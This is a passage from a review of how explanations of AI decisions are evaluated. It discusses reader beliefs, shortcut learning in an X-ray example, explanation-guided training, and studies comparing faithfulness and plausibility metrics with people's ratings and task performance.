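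Thagard's theory also treats links between parts of an explanation the same way as links from the explanation to things the reader already accepts, and its seventh principle combines them all. The Reddit study separated the two kinds of fit, and internal coherence predicted quality ratings better than external coherence did.

### When an AI system does something unexpected

If explanations are contrastive, an AI system may need to know which output its user expected. Riveiro and Thill started from this idea in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021). They predicted that a factual explanation, which gives the reason for the actual output, would suit correct outputs, and that a counterfactual explanation, built around the output the user had expected, would suit incorrect ones. Their measures included satisfaction, understanding and performance. *Explanations, expectations and empirical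 studies* (Riveiro, 2024) reports that the prediction held for correct outputs but not for incorrect ones.

In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022), Riveiro and Thill then asked people what explanations they wanted. Participants read scenarios about a program that classifies texts. One group chose their preferred explanation from a list, and another group, of 55 people, answered in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest preferred factual explanations. When the output was unexpected, no single type satisfied everyone, but people most often asked to know how the system works.

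So expectations about the output affect whether people want an explanation and which one they want. But a reader can expect a certain output without having a view about what should have caused it. These studies also don't show whether people reject a cause they find hard to believe.

Woodcock and colleagues tried to study the role of prior knowledge. They showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine, which is common, or temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head, which is much rarer. The chatbot either gave no explanation or explained the diagnosis with a list of the symptoms that had influenced it, a counterfactual, or "social proof".

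For the same type of explanation, trust differed significantly between the two diseases when the chatbot gave a list of symptoms (*p* = .001) or social proof (*p* = .049), and the difference just missed significance for the counterfactual (*p* = .053). Woodcock and colleagues attribute this to what people already knew about the diseases. However, trust also differed when the chatbot gave no explanation (*p* = .006), so at least part of the effect comes from the diagnosis rather than from how people judged an explanation. Woodcock and colleagues also suggest that the type of explanation matters more for the less familiar disease, temporal arteritis, but the result for that disease was only marginal (*p* = .09).

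Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured beliefs more carefully, although they studied what people learned from explanations, not how they rated them. In their first study, 607 laypeople decided whether to lend 10 units of money to a stranger, who could repay the loan or keep the money. The experimenters doubled any repayment, so those who lent received either 20 units or nothing. Before deciding, participants saw ten of the borrower's traits, such as patience and competitiveness. Each participant made ten decisions alone, then twenty with an AI system's predictions, then the first ten again without help. One group also saw LIME scores for every trait during the middle stage.

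While these scores were on the screen, people followed them, even against their earlier judgement. The scores increased the weight people gave to the two traits that LIME ranked highest, competitiveness by 240 per cent and patience by about 95 per cent. They reduced the weight given to agreeableness by about 45 per cent. Participants had relied on this trait most, but the AI system hardly used it.

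Bauer and colleagues also ran a second study, in which 153 property experts estimated the prices of German flats. They conclude from both studies, however, that lasting changes in people's beliefs show *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and discount information that does not. They warn that misconceptions can persist and even accumulate as a result. People may therefore follow an explanation that conflicts with their beliefs when making a particular decision, without changing those beliefs.

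There is little direct evidence. None of these experiments ran a clean test, which would show the same explanation to people with opposite beliefs about the cause it cites and compare their ratings. Belief probably affects ratings of AI explanations, since it affects what people want from an explanation and what they retain from it, but these studies don't measure by how much.

### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about the model

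For ordinary why-questions, people are often right to reject an explanation because it conflicts with their beliefs. Beliefs summarise earlier evidence, and in Bayes' theorem they supply the prior probabilities. Suppose a doctor hears that a rare disease caused a patient's cough. If the disease is 100 times rarer than the common cold and twice as likely to produce such a cough, it is still 50 times less likely to be the cause, so the doctor is right to doubt the explanation even though it fits the cough well.

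The applicant who doubts that her age mattered, by contrast, believes that 32-year-olds repay their loans as well as anyone else. That belief is about borrowers, while the explanation is about the bank's model, so her belief can be true and the explanation can still be faithful.

Her belief is still some evidence, because developers train models to predict real outcomes, and a model that performs well will often use cues that matter in the world. But this inference is indirect, and it fails when the model has learned a *shortcut*, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A shortcut will look wrong to nearly everyone because no person would think of using it.

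Beliefs about the model itself are a better guide. An engineer who knows that most of the bank's defaulters happened to be in their early thirties might expect age to rank highest, and would find the same explanation credible. A rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the rater knows. Riveiro and Thill's results add a practical difficulty, because people mostly want an explanation when the output surprises them. Shortcuts are one source of surprising outputs, so people will be inclined to disbelieve some of the explanations they need most.

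### An X-ray with a marker in the corner

A hypothetical medical case shows how this preference affects metrics. A hospital's X-ray machine prints a small marker in the corner of every image. Most of the pneumonia cases in a classifier's training data came from that hospital, so the classifier has learned to rely on the marker. It gives a new image from the same hospital a pneumonia probability of 0.92.

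Software divides the image into 100 squares, and two explanation algorithms each produce a heatmap that highlights 10 of them. One heatmap highlights the corner with the marker, and the other highlights part of the lung. A radiologist has already marked 12 squares of cloudy lung as the reason for diagnosing pneumonia, so both heatmaps can be compared with this human rationale. The lung heatmap shares 8 squares with it, so its intersection over union is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8) = 0.57. The marker heatmap shares none. For each heatmap's deletion test, the software greys out the 10 highlighted squares and runs the classifier again.

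| Heatmap | Overlap with the radiologist's rationale | Probability after deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Lung | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

The lung heatmap scores better on overlap, while the marker heatmap does better on deletion. The radiologist would presumably prefer the lung heatmap, since a letter in the corner of the image is not a medical sign of pneumonia.

The small drop for the lung does not quite prove that the classifier ignored it, because the marker might have been enough to keep the probability high, just as "wonderful" can make up for a missing "superb". The software can check by keeping only one region and greying out everything else. Suppose the probability is 0.87 with the marker alone, 0.33 with the lung alone and 0.30 with a completely grey image. The lung then adds almost nothing by itself, so the marker heatmap is the faithful one.

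It is also the more useful explanation, if someone takes it seriously. The radiologist could use it to work out that the classifier may miss pneumonia in patients from other hospitals, whereas the lung heatmap would reassure her about a classifier she should not be using.

### Training a model to look right

Some researchers have tried to fix such models by making their explanations agree with people. In *explanation-guided learning*, developers train a model with an extra penalty for explanations that differ from a human rationale:

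total loss = prediction error + *λ* × mismatch between explanation and rationale

where *λ* sets how much the mismatch counts. The hope is that a model whose heatmaps point to the lung will also look at the lung. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on images with planted shortcuts, one of which closely resembles the hospital's marker.

They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and trained models to name the item of clothing. In some datasets, a coloured square in the top left corner matched the right answer in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of images. In others, the shortcut was the background or a tint over the whole picture. They used the outline of the clothing as the rationale, as a stand-in for what human annotators would have marked.

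Two of their training methods constrained the heatmap. *Invariance* penalised any importance outside the clothing, and *Alignment* pushed the heatmap to match the clothing's outline. Two others used the outline to alter the training images. *Sufficiency* trained the model on images showing only the clothing, and *Uncertainty* trained it to be unsure when the clothing was covered.

For plausibility, Dembinsky and colleagues mainly measured the share of a heatmap's total importance that fell on the clothing. For fidelity, they used a relative of the perturbation curves:

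score = Σ (*Lᵢ* − *Mᵢ*) × ((*n* − *i* + 1) / *n*)³, summed over the removal steps *i* = 1 to *n*

*Mᵢ* is 1 if the model still gives its original answer after *i* steps of removing the most important parts first, and 0 otherwise. *Lᵢ* is the same, but with the least important parts removed first. The last factor gives early steps the most weight. With ten steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 0.6³, or about 0.22.

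They also measured what the models relied on without using heatmaps, by comparing a model's accuracy on pictures containing only the clothing with its accuracy on pictures containing only the shortcut. This is much the same check as showing the X-ray classifier the lung alone and the marker alone.

Invariance and Alignment, which are heatmap-based methods, improved plausibility most clearly, by up to 14 percentage points on average. But they raised accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average, compared with up to 4.8 points for Sufficiency. Sufficiency also did more to shift the models from the shortcut to the clothing, although its heatmaps improved less. It worked best when the shortcut was easy to cut away, such as a coloured square, and less well for a tint that also covered the clothes.

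Fidelity did not reliably improve with either change. Invariance and Alignment improved it in some cases, mostly for heatmaps computed from the model's gradients, while Sufficiency often reduced it on one of the two model architectures. In one case, Dembinsky and colleagues combined all four methods on images where the coloured square indicated the correct label 95 per cent of the time. The model became more accurate without the shortcut and relied more on the clothing. Its heatmaps also moved towards the clothing, but their fidelity fell. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training had changed the heatmaps more than the model, which still responded somewhat to the square.

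Another result suggests that the gains in plausibility did not come mainly from a change in what the model used. The training penalty applied to one kind of gradient heatmap. Plausibility improved most for closely related kinds and much less for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which probe the model by changing its input. A change in what the model used should have shown up to a similar degree in all of these methods.

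Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise it. The images were artificial, and the fidelity score has the usual weaknesses of removal metrics. They still think the approach can help when the rationale reflects real causes. But their results show that a model's explanations can come to match a rationale more closely without becoming more faithful.

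### Two ways to score highly

An annotator who marks a rationale is explaining why an answer is right. A radiologist, for example, marks the lung because cloudy lungs are a sign of pneumonia, and would mark the same area if there were no classifier. Any metric that scores agreement with such markings therefore measures how well an explanation fits what people believe about the task. These metrics include intersection over union with a marked region, the pointing game and token F1 in ERASER.

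In the X-ray case there are four possibilities:

| Classifier relies on | Heatmap highlights | Faithful? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Lung | Yes | High |
| Lung | Marker | No | Low |
| Marker | Lung | No | High |
| Marker | Marker | Yes | Low |

Overlap depends only on which areas the heatmap highlights. A high score can come from a faithful heatmap of a sound classifier or from an unfaithful heatmap of a bad one, and a developer who picks explanation algorithms by overlap will choose the lung heatmap in both cases. The score is more informative if other tests have already shown that the heatmap is faithful. Low overlap then suggests that something is wrong with the classifier, but it is no reason to change the explanation.

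Some newer metrics account for how well an explanation fits the individual reader. In *Beyond Factual Correctness*, Wang (2026) describes a recommender that suggests a prison drama to a user who likes light-hearted, comforting films. Its explanation praises the film's realistic depiction of suffering, which is accurate but is what this user avoids. Wang counts an explanation as a failure if it promotes any feature that the user has not liked before and whose estimated appeal to the user is below a threshold.

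Fit with the user is easier to justify here than in radiology, because this concerns tastes rather than beliefs and a recommendation is partly advice. But Wang presents fit as part of a broader meaning of faithfulness, and his definition has no term for why the system recommended the film. If the recommender chose the prison drama because it was popular, an explanation that cited its hopeful ending could count as faithful, while "because it is popular" could count as unfaithful.

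## Do metric scores match people's ratings?

A developer who picks an explanation algorithm by its metric scores usually hopes that people would prefer it too. Researchers can test this by computing the metric for a set of explanations, asking people to rate the same explanations, and correlating the scores with the ratings. Few have done so for explanations of AI decisions. Most of the correlations they found were weak, but some studies were too small or too noisy to reliably detect a moderate one.

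### Seven metrics for counterfactuals

In a 2026 study, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals from three models, which classified mushrooms, heart patients and obesity levels. Liedeker and colleagues correlated each of their seven metrics with five separate ratings and with a combined quality score.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score, which rewards typical examples of the new class, correlated significantly with combined quality (*r* = 0.307, *p* = .004). It accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in rated quality (*r*² ≈ 0.09). The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size.

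Within single datasets, some correlations were much larger:

| Dataset | Classes | Metrics that correlated with several ratings | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 2 | Sparsity, diversity, proximity, closeness to the data | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 7 | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart | 2 | None | Weak, in both directions |

Diversity correlated negatively with people's ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity, and such results tend to cancel out when researchers pool the data. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that for mushrooms people preferred fewer and smaller changes, which score well on sparsity and proximity, while for obesity they preferred richer explanations. They think the number of classes may help explain the difference.

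On the questionnaire, 1 was the best rating and 4 the worst. Liedeker and colleagues' interpretation is right if they flipped this scale before computing the correlations. Otherwise, the direction of every relationship is reversed, and higher trust scores would go with worse ratings. Either way, the correlations are weak overall and inconsistent across datasets.

An earlier study of loan decisions suggests that the explanations that score best on sparsity can be the ones people like least. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, asked 280 people about explanations that cited one, two or three features. People said a one-feature explanation was detailed enough in about 35 per cent of answers, compared with 50 per cent for two features and 60 per cent for three. They also found one-feature explanations the least understandable.

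People found simple lists of reasons more understandable as the lists grew from one feature to three, but they rated counterfactuals similarly whatever their length. A sparsity score, which favours shorter explanations, would rank the lists in the wrong order and give different scores to counterfactuals that people found similarly understandable. These results are preliminary and come from a single dataset.

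Proximity may also miss how much effort a change would take, which people care about. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that users and model designers may disagree about this effort. Two changes of equal size on the metric's scale can take very different amounts of effort for the person who has to make them.

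### Do several metrics together do better?

Many papers report several metrics side by side, perhaps in the hope that together they capture what people value. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues tested this with all 127 possible combinations of their seven metrics. For each combination, they trained five kinds of statistical model to predict the ratings, and measured success on counterfactuals that the model had not seen:

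*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of always guessing the average rating)

An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that. Linear regression averaged −1.25. Random forests did best of the five models but still averaged −0.47.

Liedeker and colleagues illustrate the pattern with satisfaction ratings for the heart dataset. Random forests predicted these ratings better than guessing for 95 of the 127 combinations of metrics, but their average *R*² was only 0.07. The best combination had three metrics and reached an *R*² of 0.33. Using more than three or four metrics made the predictions worse.

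The statistical models were trained on very little data. The 85 counterfactuals are divided among three datasets, so each has about 28. The procedure splits each dataset into five parts and trains on four, which leaves about 22 counterfactuals for training and five or six for testing. A regression with seven metrics can easily fit the noise in 22 cases and then predict badly, even if the metrics are related to the ratings. The strongly negative values may therefore reflect the small sample more than the metrics. The figure of 0.33, on the other hand, may be too high, because it is the best of 127 attempts and some attempts will do well by luck.

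Liedeker and colleagues conclude that current metrics cannot serve as reliable proxies for human evaluation, and that the gap is structural. Their study is too small to rule out that a better combination of the same metrics could work. It does support the weaker claim that nobody has shown these metrics to work as proxies, which should still concern anyone using them that way.

### What a small, noisy study can detect

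*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects a relationship that really exists. For a correlation *r*, the number of explanations needed for 80 per cent power is roughly:

*n* = 3 + (2.8 / artanh *r*)²

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a standard transformation for correlations. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 explanations, 0.3 takes about 85, and 0.2 takes about 194. So within one dataset, Liedeker and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The pooled data could detect correlations of about 0.3, provided that the relationship was the same in every dataset, which it apparently was not.

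Because the samples are small, some of the significant correlations are also probably overestimates. With 28 explanations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant at the usual level, so only those that came out large could reach significance. The range of significant correlations starts at about 0.37 for the obesity dataset and just above that for the mushroom dataset.

The differences between datasets are harder to explain by chance. If a metric's true correlation were near zero on every dataset, samples of this size would give its measured correlations a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 across datasets. Liedeker and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 0.31. Some of the variation is therefore probably real, and a metric validated on mushroom data may still fail on medical data.

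Raters add noise of their own. The participants in this study agreed little with one another, and disagreement makes correlations look smaller than they are. Statisticians call this *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences between explanations. A formula that always returns the same number for the same explanation has a reliability of 1. If people's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 between the formula's scores and the ratings would appear as 0.5 × √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.35. In a sample of 28, that is just short of statistical significance, so a researcher would miss this fairly strong relationship more often than not.

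Attenuation from unreliable ratings cannot explain every weak correlation. For a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.1, the ratings would need a reliability of 0.04, which would make them almost pure noise. Attenuation also cannot turn a positive correlation negative. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation for the trust score would be 0.307 / √0.5 = 0.43, which is respectable but leaves over 80 per cent of the variation in quality unexplained.

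Researchers can raise reliability by averaging ratings from more people. If a single person's rating has a reliability of 0.2, the average of *k* people's ratings has a reliability of 0.2*k* / (1 + 0.2(*k* − 1)), which is 0.56 for five people and 0.83 for twenty. This formula counts all disagreement as error. If the refused loan applicant wants a short explanation and her lawyer wants a full one, both ratings are accurate, and their average reflects neither reader's judgement. A metric that doesn't account for who is reading can at best match the average.

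The correlation between a metric and people's ratings also depends on how much the explanations in a study vary. Liedeker and colleagues generated their counterfactuals with a single algorithm, which may have produced counterfactuals with similar scores. If the explanations in a study vary only half as much on a metric as explanations do in general, a correlation of 0.5 drops to about 0.28. A metric might therefore separate good algorithms from bad ones but correlate only weakly with ratings of one algorithm's output. Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that their participants were laypeople, whose judgements may differ from those of experts.

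### Comparing texts with a reference

For natural-language explanations, most of the evidence concerns metrics that compare an explanation with a human-written reference. Most of it also dates from before 2023 and covers systems that wrote much less well than current language models.

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, collected explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events affect one another's probabilities. They asked people to rate how clear and informative the explanations were. BERTScore and BLEURT, which both use a language model to compare meanings, correlated better with the ratings than BLEU and ROUGE, which both count the words and word sequences that a text shares with its reference.

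*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports that even the best of Clinciu and colleagues' 11 metrics had an average correlation of only 0.39 with people's ratings, while the ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated at 0.82 with each other. Noise in the ratings can explain little of this difference. Two ratings with independent errors can correlate at 0.82 only if their reliability averages at least 0.82, and correcting for a reliability of 0.82 raises 0.39 to just 0.43. However, the errors may not be independent. Someone who likes a text may call it both clear and informative, which would make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

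Schuff and colleagues also describe a large study, by Kayser and others, of explanations for answers to questions about images. The best of the ten metrics in that study had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's ratings.

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) shows how a reference explanation can mislead. The study used reports from PolitiFact, a website that checks American politicians' claims. Each report runs to about 900 words and ends with a short justification of the verdict. The researchers built two systems that pick four sentences from the report as an explanation. They trained one only to match the human justification, and the other to match it and predict the verdict.

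The system that only imitated the justifications scored slightly higher on ROUGE than the one that also predicted verdicts, with 35.70 against 35.13 for single words and 13.51 against 12.90 for word pairs. Three annotators then ranked the explanations for 40 claims without knowing where each came from. On average, they ranked the system that also predicted verdicts higher, both for covering the important points (1.68 against 1.89, where 1 is best) and overall (1.90 against 2.03).

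One claim was that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The human justification in the dataset did little more than repeat the claim. The imitating system copied sentences close to that justification, so it gave no reason for the verdict. The other system stated that 699,924 of the modifications had been cancelled, which is slightly more than half. A reader needs this number, but including it lowered the overlap with the human justification.

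This example is more persuasive than the averages, in which ROUGE and the annotators narrowly favoured different systems. The gap in ROUGE was about half a point, and one of the three annotators preferred the imitating system overall. Agreement among the annotators was low, at 0.26 for coverage and 0.32 overall on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Word-overlap metrics can also give high scores to texts that explain nothing. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) notes that copying the input may score higher than a system designed to write explanations.

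### Fifteen question-answering systems

Schuff and colleagues ran their own study of systems that developers had entered in HotpotQA, a public competition. Each system receives a question with passages from ten Wikipedia articles. It returns an answer and the sentences that support it, which serve as the explanation. The competition ranks systems by *joint-F1*, which combines how much the answer and the sentences each overlap with a human-made key.

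Schuff and colleagues took ten real systems and added five artificial ones, made by mixing correct answers and sentences with random or excessive ones. Seventy-five crowdworkers, five for each system, judged 25 questions each. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on *utility*, whether it helped them decide if the answer was correct, and *consistency*, whether it helped them understand how the system had reached the answer. At the end they rated the usability of the whole system, which is reported on a scale up to 100.

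The artificial systems show most clearly what the scores respond to:

| Answer | Sentences shown | F1 for sentences | Joint-F1 | Utility | Consistency | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 83.3 |
| Random | Correct | 1.00 | 0.02 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Correct | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Random | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
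| Correct | Every sentence | 0.12 | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 85.8 |

When correct sentences accompany a random answer, the explanation still has a perfect F1, but its consistency rating drops from 6.1 to 2.1. Its utility rating falls much less, presumably because the correct sentences let people see that the answer is wrong. Joint-F1 is close to zero both in this case and when the sentences are random, so an explanation that helps people spot a wrong answer scores about the same as an irrelevant one.

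Explanations that showed every sentence were about 920 words long, compared with 58 for the concise ones, and their Joint-F1 scores were very low. Participants rated them somewhat lower than the concise explanations but found the system about as usable.

The ten real systems were much harder to tell apart. The competition ranks nine of them by joint-F1, which gives 36 pairs. In the published averages, the system with the higher joint-F1 had the higher utility in 10 pairs and the lower utility in 16, and the other 10 were ties. A better rank was therefore a poor guide to which explanations users would find useful. This isn't evidence that a high joint-F1 makes explanations worse, because most of the averages lie between 5.6 and 6.3 and come from only five people each.

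Across all fifteen systems, most correlations between metrics and ratings were below 0.5, which Schuff and colleagues call weak. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.5 means that the measures order three pairs in four the same way (ignoring ties), and for normally distributed data it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.71. These results therefore count less against the metrics than the same values would for the kind of correlation used in the counterfactual study. The crowdworkers also agreed only modestly with one another, with kappa values of 0.30 for utility and 0.33 for consistency, so noise in their ratings probably lowered the correlations somewhat.

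Schuff and colleagues also checked whether joint-F1 had become less informative over time. They calculated its correlation with the ratings for systems submitted within a 12-month window, and moved the window across about three years of submissions. The correlations started out moderately positive but weakened, and some became negative.

Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, since developers were competing on joint-F1 and may have built later systems to raise it. A less troubling possibility is that the later systems' scores were closer together, since a narrower range weakens a correlation even if nobody has exploited the metric. Each window also contains few systems, because there were only ten real ones. Whatever the cause, a correlation measured on old systems is a poor guide to new ones, and they recommend retesting proxies regularly.

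### Where metrics and ratings agree

Metric scores match people's ratings in some respects, most clearly on whether an answer is correct. Schuff and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together. The answer metrics formed one group with people's ratings of correctness. No explanation metric paired with one particular human rating in this way. Three of them, including one that checks whether the answer appears in the supporting sentences, formed a looser group with all the human ratings of explanations, but Joint-F1 was not in that group.

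Metrics can also identify extreme cases. Random supporting sentences got very low scores from both joint-F1 and the crowdworkers. Among the real systems, the one with the highest joint-F1 was also the one people found most usable. Agreement is weakest among systems of similar quality, where developers most need it to choose between them.

Metric scores also match people's ratings of grammar. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) compared BLEU and BERTScore with people's votes on explanations for commonsense questions. Both metrics were consistent with the votes on grammar, but clearly not with the votes on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. People approved of a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores. Current language models rarely make grammatical mistakes, so agreement on grammar is probably much less useful now.

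*Chain of Explanation* (2022), which examined explanations of why a post was implicitly hateful, also found that metrics that compare meanings, BERTScore and BLEURT, tracked people's ratings better than word overlap did. Unlike Clinciu and colleagues, it found that BLEU and ROUGE correlated more with informativeness than with clarity. How well a metric tracks a particular rating may therefore depend on the subject being explained.

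### Newer metrics for text

Researchers still use and design text metrics despite these results. *Tell Me Why* (2024), on fact-checking claims about public health, describes the correlation between human and automatic scores as generally quite low. It still uses automatic metrics, as most related work does, but adds human evaluation. Some of its metrics use a language model to check whether one text follows from or contradicts another, so they need no human-written reference. This avoids the problem in the mortgage example, where the better explanation lost points because the reference was poor, but it doesn't show that the new scores match people's judgements.

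*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) introduces seven metrics for how far an explanation reads as a connected account of why features mattered, rather than a list of them. They measure properties such as fluency, continuity and the use of cause and effect. Findings from social science motivated the design, but the paper acknowledges that its evaluation relies on automated measures, not large-scale human assessment. It is therefore still unclear whether readers prefer the explanations that score highly.

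*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines the criteria for its human judges separately from its metrics. Twelve people ranked 120 explanations of fact-checks by five criteria. For these judges, coverage means that an explanation includes everything in the input that matters for checking the claim. The corresponding metric counts how many passages the explanation mentions from a set that software selected beforehand. If the software selects an unimportant passage, an explanation that omits it gets a lower metric score, but the judges would not rank it lower for that. A low correlation between the judges' rankings and the metric scores would then reflect a difference in what they measure, and adding raters or explanations would not remove it.

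## Do metric scores predict what people can do with an explanation?

A metric that fails to match people's ratings could still predict their performance, because people do not always do best with the explanations they like. Researchers have tested this by giving people explanations from several algorithms, measuring how well they performed a task, and comparing the results with metric scores. Most found little relationship, but their designs could not show whether faithfulness itself affects performance. Baer and colleagues later controlled faithfulness directly and found that it did affect performance, although not every increase led to better performance.

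### Recognising faces and checking labels

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, gave people and an emotion-recognition model the same task. They used three heatmap methods to rank the pixels in photographs of happy and angry faces by their importance to the model. They then hid all but the top-ranked pixels, raising the visible share of the image from 5 to 60 per cent in ten steps. At each step, 62 online participants said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they did not know. The model classified the same masked images, so its score was a version of the insertion curve.

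People were most accurate with guided backpropagation, which traces the model's output back through the network and keeps only positive signals. They were least accurate with the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The difference was largest when about 15 per cent of the pixels were visible. No method was clearly best for the model's own accuracy, which was sometimes highest with the plain gradient.

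Biessmann and Refiano conclude that the automated scores do not reflect what helps people. But they compared only three methods, and participants could do their task without learning about the model. A method that draws clean outlines of a face will help people recognise a smile whether or not the model relied on those outlines.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had people check an AI system's work, a task closer to how they might use an explanation. The 320 lay participants saw a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Half judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large image collection, and the other half judged dog breeds. Most participants also saw one kind of explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

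| Explanation shown | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None (confidence score only) | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Separate software produced the heatmap of the most noticeable object without using the classifier, so the heatmap could be faithful to the classifier only by luck. People still did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. A heatmap tends to cover the main object whether the label is right or wrong, so it gives people little reason to accept or reject the label. Similar training images helped more on ImageNet, because people could see when the photograph did not belong with them.

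Nguyen and colleagues then correlated people's accuracy with three localisation metrics: the pointing game, intersection over union (IoU), and a stricter version of IoU in which each heatmap is either correct or incorrect. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These figures are probably too low. About 30 people used each method, and each person judged 30 of the 450 images, so only about two people judged any one image with a given heatmap. If a single answer has a reliability of 0.2, the average of two has a reliability of 0.33, and a true correlation of 0.38 would appear as 0.22. The correlations near zero would remain small after the same correction. The analysis also covered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so "accuracy" was the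 share of people who accepted the label. Localisation metrics measure plausibility better than faithfulness, so the study doesn't show whether a faithfulness metric would have done better.

Localisation scores may be more useful when the task resembles what they measure. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) proposes a change to existing heatmap methods and reports that it improved their scores against outlines of the objects in each image. In its user study, 200 participants saw heatmaps made with and without the change and were asked which class the model was focusing on. They answered more accurately with the change, and were also more confident and trusting. However, the paper was testing its own method. The participants' task was also close to what the scores measure, since identifying the object a heatmap covers is almost the same as measuring the heatmap's overlap with that object.

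### Predicting the model

People can accept or reject a label without knowing how the classifier works. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) used forward simulation instead, with 1,150 participants and three pairs of classes. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished two families of leaves that differ in details such as veins and edges. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

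Participants studied five images with the model's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. Colin and colleagues removed the heatmaps from the test because a heatmap can give away the answer without teaching anyone the rule. They scored each method by comparing its users with people who had trained without explanations:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

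A utility above 1 means that the explanations helped. The published scores combine the three rounds:

| Heatmap method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
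| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

As in the label-checking study, a heatmap unrelated to the model helped little or not at all. Real heatmaps helped with the huskies and the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. The best method also depended on the task. The plain gradient tied for worst of the six on huskies and wolves but tied for best on leaves.

Colin and colleagues compared these scores with the deletion metric. Methods that scored as more faithful were not more useful, and some of the least useful methods for huskies and leaves had some of the best deletion scores. They find this alarming because developers use such metrics to decide which methods to improve. But each task included only six methods, and by the power formula for correlations, a sample of six has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is above about 0.9.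 The study is therefore good evidence that deletion does not predict usefulness near-perfectly, but weak evidence that faithfulness makes explanations less useful.

Two other measures fitted the results better. Simpler heatmaps (those that compress into a smaller file) were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the pattern was inconclusive for leaves. Across all three tasks, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions looked alike in both classes. Colin and colleagues think this is why heatmaps failed with the foxes. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, it does not show whether the model responded to their length, shape or colour.

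Like Petsiuk and colleagues, Colin and colleagues object to scoring heatmaps against human annotations, because a classifier may not use the features a person would. Their husky model, for example, used the snow, and a heatmap that covered the animal would have hidden this while scoring well on overlap.

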